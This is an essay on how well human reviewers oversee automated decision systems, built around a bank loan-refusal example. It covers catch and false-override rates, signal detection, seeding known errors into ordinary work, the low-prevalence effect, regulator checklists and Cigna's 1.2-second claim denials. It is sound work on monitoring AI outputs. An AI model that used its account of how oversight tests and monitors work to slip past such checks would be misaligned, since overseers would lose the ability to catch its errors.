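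Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists, one of professions whose experts perform well and one of professions whose experts perform poorly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor who is skilled with hard figures such as accounts receivable may do much worse with softer evidence such as signs of fraud, although the same qualification covers both. *Expertise of Court Judges* (2010) similarly argues that judges' expert performance should be assessed through the specific tasks their field requires, not through general characteristics.

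Kahneman and Klein use the approval of personal loans as an example of work that algorithms should take over from people, which makes lending an awkward case for anyone who wants a human reviewer. Few borrowers default, so the cues that predict default are weak and hard to learn, but a formula at least applies them consistently. They also cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly from clinical psychology and medicine, that compared professionals' judgements with mechanical ones. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the professionals did better in 8, and 65 showed no difference.

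But reviewing the loan file involves two tasks. One is to predict whether a person with a given income and history will repay, and here the employee has little reason to trust his instincts over the score. The other is to notice that the income figure misrepresents this applicant's earnings. A payslip marked "parental pay", followed by two at full salary, is a strong cue that a person can learn to recognise. The employee may therefore be right to override the system because of the payslips but wrong to override it because the applicant seems reliable, and his certificate doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of judgment.

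A reviewer's confidence doesn't show whether his judgment is sound. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, because people can't tell from the inside whether an intuition comes from skill. As a young officer in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could foresee how each would perform. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. Some professionals, such as weather forecasters and engineers, know their limits better and typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. Kahneman and Klein connect this with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error.

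### Do reviewers find out whether they were right?

If the employee confirms the refusal, the bank makes no loan, and nobody finds out whether the woman would have repaid it. If he reverses the refusal, the bank finds out over the years of the loan whether she repays it, but he learns this only if somebody tells him.

He is also likely to hear about a biased selection of his mistakes. Suppose he reverses 40 refusals in a year and confirms 2,000. If four of the 40 borrowers default, a manager may well mention it. If 200 of the 2,000 refused applicants would have repaid, he hears only about the few who complain. After several years, he might sensibly conclude that reversing refusals is risky and confirming them is safe, and he would have more experience but be no better at spotting a wrong refusal.

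Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which feedback misleads. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that particular patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so infected them. Their illness then seemed to confirm his judgment. A loan refusal can have a similar but milder effect. The applicant may borrow elsewhere at a higher rate, miss payments she could have met at the bank's rate, and end up with a credit record that seems to justify the refusal.

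Some reviewers get much better feedback. A manager who asks an employee about a lateness alert can learn the same afternoon that the employee was at the dentist. Years of practice in that job may teach something that years of confirming loan refusals do not. Membership of an established profession does not guarantee useful feedback either. *Experience, Expertise and Expert-Performance Research in Public Accounting* argues that, for many tasks in public accounting, ordinary work is unlikely to provide enough learning for expert performance.

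Automation can also weaken the skills that a qualification certified. A central dilemma, according to Gaube and colleagues, is that reliance on AI may undermine the expertise needed to oversee it, because people practise less and lose the feedback they used to get. A loan officer who qualified before the bank bought its scoring system may have decided hundreds of applications without it, while a colleague with the same certificate who joined afterwards may never have done so.

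### When checking is harder than deciding

The Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) doubts that everyone who can make a decision can also check one. Its March 2025 consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention*, notes that evaluating an algorithm can be more complex than making the decision itself. The authority expects reviewers to have the knowledge and skills to make the decision, plus at least a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. Its suggested questions for organisations include whether reviewers could decide without the algorithm, whether they know basic statistics, and whether they have more information than the algorithm had.

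The draft's examples show why the extra information matters. A fraud system may flag an exceptionally high amount that a person would recognise as a misplaced comma. Another system may draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the person's address is protected. A reviewer needs little training to correct either error, but has to see the original entry and be free to ask about it.

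Where a decision needs specialised knowledge, as in medicine, the Dutch Data Protection Authority accepts that one person may be unable to master both the subject and the algorithm. It suggests a "team-in-the-loop", in which the people deciding the case work with colleagues who can evaluate the system. The final version of its guidance followed on 23 July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) describes it as requiring reviewers to consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The Dutch government's notice on Digital Government, *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025), gives the assessment of credit applications as an example.

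The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary of responses to the draft, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), reports that some respondents went further. They considered meaningful review impossible where nobody can explain the data and algorithm in terms a person understands, as with machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. This goes too far for the loan example, where the employee can discover from two payslips that the refusal is wrong without understanding how the model works. The objection is much stronger when no such evidence exists. The draft describes software that infers leadership qualities from the style of an applicant's cover letter. An assessor who interviews the applicant and finds little leadership has only that impression to weigh against a score of 9, and may well defer to the score.

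People who are good at a task can still struggle to check an AI system's work on it, as a small study of exam marking shows. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with twelve people who had experience of grading in psychology or computer science. They had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most began by marking every answer themselves and comparing the results, but soon found this unworkable. One participant blamed old habits brought back by the layout of the answers. On reflection, the groups preferred to look for the system's weak points and concentrate on a subset, such as answers with zero or full marks. The study did not measure how many errors they caught, so it shows only that experienced graders tend to approach oversight as grading.

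Faas and colleagues distinguish domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. In the bank, the certified lender is a domain expert, and the analyst who knows about the averaging is closer to an oversight expert. Either of them might approve the refusal when reviewing it alone, but they could catch the error together if the bank arranged for them to discuss this file briefly.

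Members of a team may each assume that another has checked the output. Gaube and colleagues identified this spreading of responsibility as a risk when they worked through a hiring system with two designated overseers. Respondents to the Dutch consultation worried that an organisation might instead blame an individual reviewer for errors that stem from wider choices about the system. One recommended writing down the steps a reviewer can take when in doubt about an output. A lender who can put a refusal on hold and send the file to the analyst is in a much better position than one who can only accept or reject the output.

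### What a reviewer needs besides knowledge

All four abilities concern what the reviewer can find out and work out. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, treat this as one condition among four. They start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

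- causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects;
- epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what to do about it;
- self-control, which covers being able to choose a course of action and follow it through;
- fitting intentions, so that the person actually wants to do the job the role requires.

The employee has causal power, since his "reverse" button works and the bank will honour his decision. He lacks epistemic access as long as the payslips are missing. His self-control may be adequate at nine in the morning and poor by the sixtieth file, when he can no longer concentrate. His intentions may fit the role less well if his bonus depends on how many files he clears, or if he has to write a report when he overrides the system but not when he confirms its decision.

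Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of four conditions. They argue that a competent person is more likely to gain epistemic access, keep self-control and use causal power properly, but that competence does not guarantee any of these. They also treat domain expertise and training for oversight as separate influences, linking expertise mainly to epistemic access and sometimes to causal power. Training can in principle support all four conditions, for example by showing people the system's errors beforehand or teaching them to notice when their attention is slipping. On this account, a lending certificate is weak evidence that its holder will still be reading carefully at the end of a shift.

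The first three conditions together are also the paper's definition of moral responsibility. An employee who can't see the deposits therefore isn't morally responsible for missing the parental leave, even though his name is on the refusal. The bank may be responsible, because it decided what he would see.

The scheme is harder to use as a rule. Sterz and colleagues say that effectiveness comes in degrees and that the level required varies with the context, but they leave open how much is enough. They defend this vagueness as necessary for a definition that has to fit both factory robots and university admissions. But a compliance officer choosing reviewers needs a yes or no on each candidate, which is clearly easier to get by checking for a credential.

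### The case for credentials

An employer, such as a bank, can verify a licence before the holder reviews anything. If it waited for proof that the person could judge a particular case, it would never let anyone start. An inspector can also compare a list of reviewers with a professional register in an afternoon, without reopening any decisions.

Requiring a professional qualification also gives the organisation some legal certainty. Sterz and colleagues criticise the AI Act's open-ended oversight rules for leaving companies unsure which measures will satisfy a court. An insurer knows whether its reviewer is a licensed physician, but if the law requires only sufficient understanding, it may find out years later that a judge disagrees with its choice. The people affected also benefit, because an insurer can't meet a licensing requirement by declaring its call-centre staff competent.

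A credential also requires a minimum level of knowledge, so it should exclude people who, like the analyst, know the scoring system well but have no background in lending.

A professional body can also revoke a credential it backs. A physician who signs denials without reading them risks a disciplinary case and, at worst, the end of their career, so they have a reason to refuse when an employer asks for faster approvals. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the licence then supports fitting intentions as well as knowledge. Holders of a training-course certificate usually face no such risk. However, discipline depends on somebody noticing the mistake, which is unlikely when nobody contests the denial.

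The strongest reason to keep credentials is that, without them, a firm might be able to appoint anyone who passed its own test of case competence, and it would have an interest in making that test easy. An outside body that examines thousands of candidates has less reason to pass a particular bank's staff. The weaknesses of credentials are therefore a better reason to add a further requirement, as medicine and aviation do, than to drop credentials.

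### Authorisation by task in hospitals and aviation

In the United States, a state medical licence generally allows a doctor to practise any branch of medicine. Hospitals then grant each doctor privileges, which specify what that doctor may do there. A surgeon might have privileges for hernia repair and gallbladder removal but not for weight-loss surgery. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, requires participating hospitals to define each surgeon's privileges according to competence and to keep a roster of those privileges. The Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, requires them to carry out a focused evaluation of a doctor's performance when they grant a new privilege, and to decide on privileges afresh at least every three years.

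A pilot with a commercial licence also needs a type rating to fly an Airbus A320, which covers that family of aircraft. The pilot earns the rating through specific training and a flight test, usually in a simulator. Under EU rules, it normally lasts a year, and the pilot has to pass a proficiency check to renew it. To carry passengers, the pilot must also have made at least three take-offs, approaches and landings in the previous 90 days, in an aircraft of that type or a suitable simulator. Even a pilot with 15,000 hours has to meet this requirement again after four months on leave.

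A bank could copy much of this. It could authorise the employee to review income-based refusals of salaried applicants under the current version of the scoring system, and require a separate authorisation for the self-employed. The authorisation could lapse if he has not examined such a file for three months, or if the developer changes how the score treats income. The last rule needs care, because somebody has to decide which changes are big enough to end the authorisation. Regulators allowed pilots with a rating on the older Boeing 737 to fly the 737 MAX after brief additional training that did not cover a new automatic flight-control function. That function contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

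The comparison is weaker for sorting cases. A hospital usually knows that a patient needs a hernia repair before it chooses the surgeon. The bank can send the fisherman's application to someone who can read irregular accounts, because "self-employed" is on the form. But it can't send the woman's file to a specialist in parental leave until somebody has recognised that leave is the issue, which is most of the work of reviewing the file.

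Recent practice is also weaker evidence of competence for a loan reviewer than for a pilot. Three landings in 90 days are some evidence that a pilot can land, since everyone on board would notice a bad one, but an employee can confirm 300 loan refusals in that time without assessing any of them. Pilots also practise on failures that an instructor has chosen, such as an engine fire just after take-off, and the instructor can see at once whether they respond correctly. The nearest equivalent for a loan reviewer would be a file for which the bank already knows the right decision.

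## How can one test whether a reviewer catches wrong outputs?

The most direct way to test a reviewer is to mix outputs already known to be right or wrong into the ordinary cases and record what the reviewer does with them. The test has to measure both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer changes. A bank that measured only the catch rate would give a perfect score to an employee who reversed every refusal, including the correct ones.

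### When does review reduce errors?

The EDPS (2025) regards oversight as effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. For a yes/no decision in which both kinds of mistake are equally bad, a short formula gives the condition. Let e be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, h the catch rate and f the false override rate. Review leaves the wrong outputs that the reviewer missed, e(1 − h), and adds the correct outputs that the reviewer spoiled, (1 − e)f. The error rate after review is therefore:

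e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers that rate only if the reviewer corrects more errors than he introduces, so f must be below h·e/(1 − e).

Suppose a bank's system proposes 2,000 refusals and 5% of them, or 100, are wrong. An employee corrects 40 of the wrong refusals and misses 60. He also wrongly reverses 3% of the 1,900 correct refusals, which is 57. The bank ends up with 117 wrong decisions, or 5.85%, compared with 100 without his review. If he wrongly reversed only 1% of the correct refusals, the total would be 79, or 3.95%. His review reduces the number of errors only if he wrongly reverses less than about 2.1% of the correct refusals.

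The limit on how many correct refusals the employee can overturn gets stricter as the system improves. If only 1% of refusals are wrong and he still catches 40% of those, he introduces more errors than he corrects once he overturns more than about one correct refusal in 250. An employee who was useful when the bank bought the system may therefore do net harm after an upgrade, even though his work is no worse.

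The override rate is the easiest figure to collect, but it shows little about whether a reviewer catches wrong outputs. The employee who wrongly overturns 57 correct refusals makes 97 overrides in all, or 4.85% of the files. Fewer than half of his overrides are right, yet the rate is so close to the system's 5% error rate that a manager might think he was catching nearly every error. The same number of overrides could leave only 3 wrong decisions if all of them were right, or 197 if all of them were wrong.

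The formula works for yes/no decisions because reversing a wrong answer makes it right. If the output is a credit limit, an employee can notice that £500 is too low but replace it with £8,000, which is too high. A test of such decisions has to check the new figure as well as whether the employee objected to the old one.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

If one mistake is more harmful than the other, the break-even false override rate must be multiplied by the harm of a missed wrong output divided by the harm of a false override. If turning away a good borrower is three times as harmful as lending to someone who can't repay, the break-even rate rises from 2.1% to 6.3%, so the employee who wrongly reverses 3% of correct refusals now does more good than harm. If the bad loan is three times as harmful as the wrong refusal, the rate falls to 0.7%, and even an employee who wrongly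 reverses 1% of correct refusals does more harm than good.

The bank and the applicant may disagree about this ratio. The bank might compare £600 of lost profit on a good loan with a £4,000 loss on a bad one, while the applicant counts the higher interest she will pay elsewhere. The same test results could then justify keeping a reviewer by her figures even if the bank's figures justify removing him. Somebody has to decide what each kind of error costs before anyone can use the results to judge whether a reviewer is good enough.

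### Sensitivity and the threshold for overriding

A reviewer can catch a larger share of wrong outputs by getting better at recognising them, or merely by overriding more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) separates the two with signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell wrong outputs from correct ones. Response bias is the reviewer's tendency to report an error given the evidence they perceive. It can be pictured as a threshold, the amount of evidence the reviewer requires before overriding.

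*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulas as part of its design for a test of how well people work with AI. If h is the catch rate and f is the false override rate, sensitivity is z(h) − z(f) and the threshold is −½[z(h) + z(f)], where z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. A reviewer who overrides wrong and correct outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero. For a reviewer who catches 40% of wrong outputs and overrides 3% of correct ones, the positions are −0.25 and −1.88, so sensitivity is about 1.63 and the threshold about 1.07. A reviewer who also catches 40% but overrides only 1% of correct outputs has a sensitivity of about 2.07, so he is better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones.

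In the table, sensitivity stays at 1.63 and only how readily the employee overrides refusals changes. The 2,000 refusals are the same as before, with 100 of them wrong, and the evidence is assumed, as usual, to follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column counts each wrong refusal as three points and each wrong approval as one.

| Overrides | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions | Cost in points |
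|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 0% | 100 | 300 |
| Rarely | 16% | 0.4% | 92 | 260 |
| Sometimes | 40% | 3% | 117 | 237 |
| Often | 80% | 22% | 430 | 470 |

If both kinds of error count equally, this employee should override rarely, and even then he removes only 8 of the 100 errors. To do much better, he needs more sensitivity, which might come from seeing the payslips. If wrong refusals count triple, he does best by overriding sometimes. Under either weighting, a reviewer with his sensitivity should not aim to catch 80% of errors, although a manager who looked only at catches would reward him for it.

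The best threshold depends on the odds that an output is correct and on how bad each kind of error is. Here 95% of refusals are correct and 5% are wrong, so if both errors are equally bad, Peh and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of 19. The employee should override a refusal only on evidence at least 19 times as likely to accompany a wrong refusal as a correct one. A payslip marked "parental pay" followed by two at full salary probably meets that threshold, but a well-written covering letter doesn't. If upholding a wrong refusal is three times as bad as overriding a correct one, the threshold falls to about six.

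*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result for people who can accept or reject an AI system's advice. Leaning towards acceptance helps if the system is more accurate than the person and can hurt if it is less accurate. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that evaluations based on accuracy and agreement with the AI can fail to show that a tool's design has shifted its users' threshold.

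### Why people miss rare errors

People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it rarely appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of displays containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

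Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary screening work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. This raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found 7 of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in ordinary work.

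A clinic differs from a laboratory in more than how often cancer appears, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues point out that motivation should, if anything, have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. Whatever the cause, a test in which half the files are wrong could produce a catch rate of 88% for reviewers who catch 70% in their daily work.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people required much more evidence before reporting one, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. Professionals were not significantly less prone to this shift than novices. Smaller studies tended to report bigger shifts, which may mean that some weaker results went unpublished and that the average shift is too large. The title of a 60-person study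 by Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) gives another explanation: *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Some of this caution is sensible. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best threshold for calling a refusal wrong rises from 19 to 99 when the share of wrong refusals falls from 5% to 1%. In cancer screening, a miss is usually much worse than a false alarm, so the same caution can be harmful.

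The low-prevalence effect may differ between X-ray images and loan files. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, they put more borderline items into it, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. A loan employee also seldom learns whether he was right, so the bank has to measure which way his threshold has moved.

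### Seeding errors into ordinary work

To test whether reviewers catch wrong outputs, a tester can place known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and ways of failing need to be evaluated directly. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure for checking AI judgement in science in which the tester establishes the answer independently, preserves a verified reference, introduces one known change, and records the time taken and what the checker could access. Because there is only one change, the tester knows exactly what the reviewer found or missed.

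A bank could adapt this to loan refusals as follows.

1. Staff outside the lending team build fictitious applications from closed files, with new names and account numbers.
2. Experienced lenders, with all the documents and plenty of time, agree on the right decision for each.
3. The testers give some files a wrong refusal, for example by averaging in seven months of parental pay.
4. They give other files a correct refusal that looks suspicious, such as one for a parent who is back on full pay but has agreed to work half-time from next month.
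5. They release the files slowly into the normal queue and block any letter or payment that would follow.
6. They record each decision, the reasons, the time and the documents the employee opened, and then calculate both rates for each type of file.

The correct refusals that look suspicious matter because, as Peh and colleagues point out, reviewers can do well on a test that counts only caught errors by being suspicious. Their own test mixes true but surprising statements with the errors. They first instructed a model to state a falsehood about a candidate's materials, but it declined and sometimes explained why, which gave the test away. They now use code to insert the errors after the model has replied.

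The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory, has run such tests. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the laboratory's quality division invents suspects, picks addresses from online maps and packs samples in police envelopes. For a drink-driving case, staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration and remove the vendor's label. Between 2015 and 2018 they submitted 973 blind samples. The laboratory completed 901, and analysts recognised only 51 as tests.

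Disguising tests this way takes work, but *Blind testing in firearms* notes that analysts may behave differently when they know they are being tested, which can inflate accuracy. Hundl and colleagues cite a 1977 study in which laboratories made more errors, both misses and false alarms, on blind samples than on those they knew were tests.

Blind testing is possible with reviewers' consent. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study had agreed to take part, yet none reported recognising an inserted case during ordinary work. A bank could likewise tell its employees that it inserts test files without telling them which ones.

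### How many test cases are enough?

If an employee catches 20 of 50 seeded errors, the best estimate of his catch rate for wrong refusals is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. With 200 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%.

The false override rate is harder to test because the break-even point is so low. An employee who wrongly reverses none of 50 correct refusals could still have a false override rate of nearly 6%. To show with 95% confidence that his rate is below the break-even point of 2.1%, he would have to review about 140 correct refusals without wrongly reversing any, and the 2.1% figure assumes that his catch rate is 40%.

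If the bank seeds one error per hundred files to keep errors rare, it needs 5,000 files to include 50 seeded errors. At fifteen minutes per file, the review takes 1,250 hours, or about nine months of one person's work. The bank can get results sooner by pooling its reviewers. Evans and colleagues similarly treated a whole radiology practice as one observer, because each radiologist saw only about eight test cases. However, a pooled catch rate of 40% could hide the difference between one employee who catches 70% and another who catches 10%.

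Pooling different kinds of file causes a similar problem. An employee who catches 18 of 25 errors in parental leave files and 2 of 25 in files from self-employed applicants also scores 20 out of 50. He may have case competence on the first kind of file, but he would probably miss an error in a self-employed fisherman's file.

### Judging cases without the system, and judging them twice

A seeded error can show that an employee missed something, but not why. To find out, the bank can give him files with known answers, hide the score and the proposed decision, and ask him to decide from the documents. It then compares his results with those on similar files where he saw a wrong proposal. To keep the comparison fair, half the reviewers can see a given file with the proposal and half without it, and the two groups swap for the next file.

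Suppose employees approve 90% of returning parents when they see no proposal but only 40% when the system proposes refusal. They can evidently read the payslips, so automation bias is a likely explanation, or perhaps a screen that leads them to stop at the score. If they approve only 40% either way, they probably lack knowledge, documents or time. Testing employees without the system does not measure how well they catch its errors, because deciding a case is a different task from checking a proposed decision.

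Independent double review doesn't require knowing the correct answer in advance. In the Houston laboratory's blind verifications, a second firearms examiner studies the same evidence without seeing the first examiner's notes or conclusions. A manager compares the results, and then the examiners discuss them. Hiding the first reviewer's decision is essential because a colleague who sees it may just agree with it.

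Agreement between two reviewers can be misleading when nearly all outputs get the same answer. Two reviewers who each confirm a random 95% of refusals would agree on about 90% of files without reading any. Two careful reviewers may also miss the same error, for example because their screen omits parental leave. Disagreements are more useful because at least one of the two must be wrong, and a third person with the full file can find out which.

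Double review is also a quick way to estimate false overrides. In the example of 2,000 refusals, the employee made 97 overrides, 57 of them false, and a colleague could recheck all 97 in a few days. His 60 misses are scattered among 1,903 confirmations, so a 10% sample of those would contain only about six misses. A bank with limited time might therefore recheck every override and use seeded errors to estimate the catch rate.

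### What can logs of time and reasons show?

Time stamps are better evidence that a review was rushed than that it was good. An employee who had the payslips open for fifteen minutes may have read them closely or spent the time on a phone call.

Written reasons help when they refer to something specific. A colleague can check "Parental pay from March to September, full salary since" against the file, while "income insufficient" may only repeat the system's proposal. The log has to cover confirmations as well as overrides, because when an employee misses a wrong output, the result looks like an ordinary confirmation.

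Asking reviewers how sure they are is a poor way to test whether they catch wrong outputs. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes faulty with no outward sign. Participants often felt highly confident while missing the hidden faults. Some ran checks too general to reveal the problem, and some saw evidence of it but misread it, though a log would have recorded activity in both cases.

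### What do regulators recommend?

The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment tool for EU institutions published in May 2026, includes most of these tests. It suggests regularly injecting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, as long as this harms neither their performance nor anyone's case. It also suggests testing operators periodically without the system, having more than one person independently oversee decisions with serious effects, and recording every override. Auditors should sample the decision logs at a defined rate, for example 10%, and include both positive and negative outcomes.

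The EDPS gives the error detection rate and override frequency as examples of indicators to track. An organisation that also knew how often the system was wrong could use them to calculate the false override rate, the share of correct outputs that reviewers override. For example, if 5% of outputs are wrong, reviewers detect 40% of those errors, and they override 4.85% of all outputs, the false override rate is 3%. The EDPS adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly should not be used until it is fixed.

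The ICO's *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, puts more weight on planning. It calls for a documented test plan (with the sampling method and size, target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances), a log of overrides with reasons, a manageable caseload and reports to senior management. It also mentions "mystery shopping" as an option, in which someone supplies deliberately misleading information if the reviewer disagrees with the AI. This would apparently test whether a reviewer who has noticed a mistake sticks to that judgement, which a seeded error alone would not show.

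The ICO recognises that reviewers can introduce errors, and suggests tools to detect those errors. Neither the ICO nor the EDPS sets a minimum catch rate, and the EDPS says its checklist is not a formal compliance tool. An organisation could therefore tick the checklist's box for anomaly injections even if the test showed that its reviewers miss nine in ten of the injected anomalies.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a choice between checklists, which are easy to use but may rest on the assumption that oversight works, and experiments, which can demonstrate that it works but need time and expertise. Results from one setting may not carry over to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining the two, for instance by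 running an experiment where a checklist is inconclusive. Testing seems a modest burden for a bank with thousands of similar refusals a year, but an employer that uses software to fill three posts a year could never seed enough cases to learn much about its own reviewers.

### What has airport screening learned?

Airports have long used seeded errors to test security staff. Bombs and guns are so rare in passengers' bags that screeners could work for years without learning whether they would notice one. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).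 The regulators' advice on automated decisions includes no such consequence for reviewers who miss errors.

The projected threats are not always convincing. Riz à Porta and colleagues showed 600 test images to 51 screeners at a European airport, who judged 34% unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through other objects, and others lay where no attacker would hide them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag.

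Screeners at that airport caught 88% of projected threats on average, which probably overstates how many real ones they would catch. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a report of miss rates as high as 95% among baggage screeners. The two figures come from different settings, so comparing them doesn't show how large the overstatement is. Projected-threat scores are more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

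Seeding may also improve the performance it measures. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for rare letters. They scattered extra trials with a known target and feedback among the real ones. In one experiment, students found 75.6% of the real targets with the extra trials and 68.0% without them, and false alarms did not significantly increase. An earlier experiment that used bursts of frequent targets also raised detection, but with more false alarms.

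The gain did not extend to unseeded targets. When students looked for both T and O but the extra trials contained only one of the letters, they got no better at finding the other. A bank that seeds only parental-leave cases may see its measured catch rate rise while its employees still miss errors about self-employed applicants. It needs to vary the seeded errors and hold some kinds back so it can check whether any improvement is general.

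Feedback on every ordinary case may have the opposite effect. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards caution in studies that gave feedback after each trial, perhaps because people were repeatedly told that nothing had been there. Becker and colleagues think that seeded targets help by making targets seem more common. Seeding could therefore do harm if the bank's system is very accurate, because employees who overestimate its errors may start to override correct refusals.

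### What if nobody knows the right answer?

A bank can make its tests of reviewers realistic by reusing mistakes its system has made. But it learns of most mistakes through complaints, so the tests would leave out errors that applicants had no way to notice, such as a debt that the system counted twice in a score they never saw.

Some outputs can be checked against facts. An applicant either is or isn't back on full pay, so a wrong income figure makes a good seeded error. But whether she will repay is uncertain even with perfect documents. If a lender approves ten people who each have a 90% chance of repaying, one default doesn't show that he made a mistake. The answer key should therefore record what a well-informed lender would have decided on the evidence available at the time, not how the loan turned out.

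The bank can learn how often its refusals are wrong by lending to a small random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If 30 of 200 repay, then about 15% of the people it refuses would have repaid. The bank would lose money on many of the other 170 loans, and some of those borrowers would end up with debts they can't manage, which is why few banks could do this on a large scale.

It is even harder to test whether a reviewer catches unfair outputs, because people disagree about the standard of fairness as well as the facts. Langer and colleagues argue in their work on signal detection that a tester must choose a standard before counting a reviewer's hits and misses. In the hiring example with a selection ratio of 75%, a reviewer who objects has caught an error under the provider's 80% rule but may have wrongly overridden the system under another definition of fairness. A test can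 show whether reviewers apply the chosen standard consistently, but not whether that standard is the right one.

When no answer key is possible, a tester can check how the reviewer worked. The Houston laboratory can't guarantee that an object somebody has handled will yield a usable fingerprint. If an analyst finds none, the laboratory counts the test case as passed as long as the analyst used the correct sequence of techniques. A bank could check whether an employee opened the latest payslips and asked about an unexplained gap in pay. That would catch careless reviews, but an employee could follow every step and still draw the wrong conclusion.

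## How often do reviewers simply approve what the system says?

Reviewers simply approve outputs at widely different rates in the few workplaces where figures are public. Spanish police officers keep about 95% of the risk scores their software produces, and by an early count, counsellors in Polish job centres kept more than 99% of their system's results. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, disagreed with their tool about a third of the time. High agreement may only mean that a system is usually right, so a review too short for the reviewer to have opened the file is stronger evidence of rubber-stamping.

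### Reviews too short to read the file

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, is the clearest case. Its PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") checks each billed test or treatment against a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna covers it. If the patient's diagnosis is on the list, the system approves the claim automatically. If it isn't, the system sends a proposed denial to a medical director, a doctor whom Cigna employs to review claims.

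Internal Cigna records obtained by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum show that the company's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims flagged by its system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would take about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor described signing 50 denials at a time in ten seconds. Reviewers who approve in batches can easily skip the details, as a Citigroup trader did in 2022 by clicking past a pop-up that listed hundreds of warnings.

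Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors did not see patients' records before signing. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these denials. The timings and the testimony agree, so together they are strong evidence of rubber-stamping, even without an override rate. The doctors were professionally qualified, but they couldn't competently judge a case without looking at it.

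The figures do not show how many denials were wrong. Muney defends the list as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and most of the denials may be correct. But a doctor who signs 50 of them in ten seconds can't identify the ones that are wrong.

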